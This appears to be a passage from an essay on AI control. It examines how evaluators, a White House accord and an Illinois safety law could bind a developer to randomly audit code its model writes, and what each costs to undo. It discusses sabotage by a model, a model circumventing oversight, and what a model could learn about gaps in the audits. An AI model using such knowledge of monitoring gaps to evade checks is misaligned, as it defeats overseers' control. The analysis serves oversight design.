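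In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people are too few to audit a frontier AI laboratory. That is true if they have to read the models' outputs themselves, but checking whether the laboratory reads them takes much less work. Suppose evaluators pick at random 50 of the changes selected for audit and ask for the reports. If the laboratory skipped one audit in five, they would almost certainly find at least one report missing. If it skipped one in twenty, they would have a 92% chance of finding one missing. The number they need to check hardly depends on whether the laboratory selects 1,000 changes or a million.

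The evaluators would need access to the draws as well as the reports, and would have to repeat the check, preferably on dates the developer can't predict. None of the agreements described above is known to include such a check. The evaluators would also have to plant some violations to test how carefully reviewers read.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Under its four layers of control, each company monitors its models during training and deployment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an independent external auditor, and appoints an independent committee of its board to oversee the other three layers.

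The internal team is the part of the accord that comes closest to a commitment to audit. Its task is to ensure that "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If a company intended to audit a quarter of its model's code changes, the team ought to notice when reviewers read only a tenth of them. But a company that never planned any random audits could follow the accord without starting them.

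Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also creates no common auditor and specifies no single method of testing, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the one-page document as an endorsement of corporate self-policing. A signatory that dropped its audits would face criticism but no penalty under the accord.

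Monthly reports to an independent board committee could still make it harder for a manager to end the audits to save 130,000 a year. The committee has no quarterly budget to meet, so it is a plausible holder of the second signature needed to lower the audit rate. The company would have to give it that power, which the accord doesn't require.

### The Illinois law

Illinois has gone further by making developers' promises legally binding. The main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)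 notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

The Act addresses several problems of delegation. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. These rules remove the incentive to invent faults and the simplest reward for overlooking them. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe any material departure from the requirements. The developer must then publish the report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

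Each framework must also describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Random audits of the code a model writes would be one way to manage these risks, but the Act doesn't mention them or set a rate. The annual auditor checks the developer's compliance with its duties, not the outputs of its models, so it can check an audit rate only if the framework contains one.

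If a developer put an audit rate in its framework, failing to keep to it would violate the law. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the coding company's costs are in dollars, skipping its audits would save it $130,000 a year, so the maximum first penalty would exceed seven years of savings. But a developer whose model wrote a hundred times as many changes would save $13 million a year, more than four times the maximum penalty for a later violation. The published report might deter a developer of that size more than the fine would.

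Developers can also legally escape their audit commitments by changing their frameworks. They must publish a material change and its justification within 30 days, but they do not have to announce it in advance, as commitment would require. A developer could stop auditing on the first of the month and reveal it at the end, after the coding model had written more than 4,000 code changes. A developer that wanted the model to believe in its audits could promise in its framework to announce any reduction four weeks before it took effect.

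The Act may do more to support honest announcements. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer whose framework stated an audit rate of 25% would risk a penalty if it claimed to follow the framework while auditing only 5%. Employees who assess and manage serious safety risks also have legal protection if they report a violation of the Act, and large developers must let them report violations anonymously within the company. These protections increase the chance that a bluff will be exposed.

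The law covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't apply to a company that only uses someone else's model to write code, and it wouldn't cover most sabotage of a login page, even at a large developer. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, so a customer harmed by missing audits can't use the Act to enforce the audits.

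### What each arrangement would cost to undo

These outside arrangements can make it harder for a developer to abandon audits of a random share of its own model's outputs once it has promised them, though none requires such audits. In the strongest combination available, a published framework would set the audit rate and the method of randomly selecting changes, an automatic gate would enforce both, and outside evaluators would compare the selections with the reports. From 2028, the Illinois auditor could check the same records each year. The developer could then end the audits quietly only if people with different employers and different interests stayed silent.

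A model might know little about this unless the overseer tells it. Models whose training ended before September 2026 can't have learned about the accord or the embedded evaluators from their training data. A model with internet access could read the Illinois Act and the evaluators' published reports, which are harder for one overseer to fake than a sentence in the model's instructions. But it couldn't tell from these documents whether the developer had audited anything since the latest report.

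| Arrangement | Who can undo it | Cost of undoing it | Could a model know of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic draw and gate | An administrator | A few minutes' work and a visible change of settings | Yes, if it can see the record of draws and audits |
| Reviewers paid in advance | The company's managers | 36,400 over three months' notice | Only if the overseer shows it the contract |
| Delay and second signature | A manager with the rate's owner, or an administrator | Up to 10,000 for four more weeks of audits | Only if the overseer tells it the rule |
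| Outside audit firm | The company and the firm, possibly in secret | The firm's future profits if someone exposes them | It could see the contract but not a private deal |
| Company safety framework | The company's leaders | Public criticism | Yes, but not whether the company follows it |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, by ending or not renewing the agreement | Public criticism, including from the evaluators | Yes, from published reports, after a delay |
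| White House accord | Any company that signed it | Public and political criticism | Yes, but it contains no audit rate |
| Illinois Act | The legislature, though a developer can amend its own framework | A published justification for amending it, or up to $1 million for a first breach and $3 million for each later one | Yes, from the Act and the yearly audit reports |
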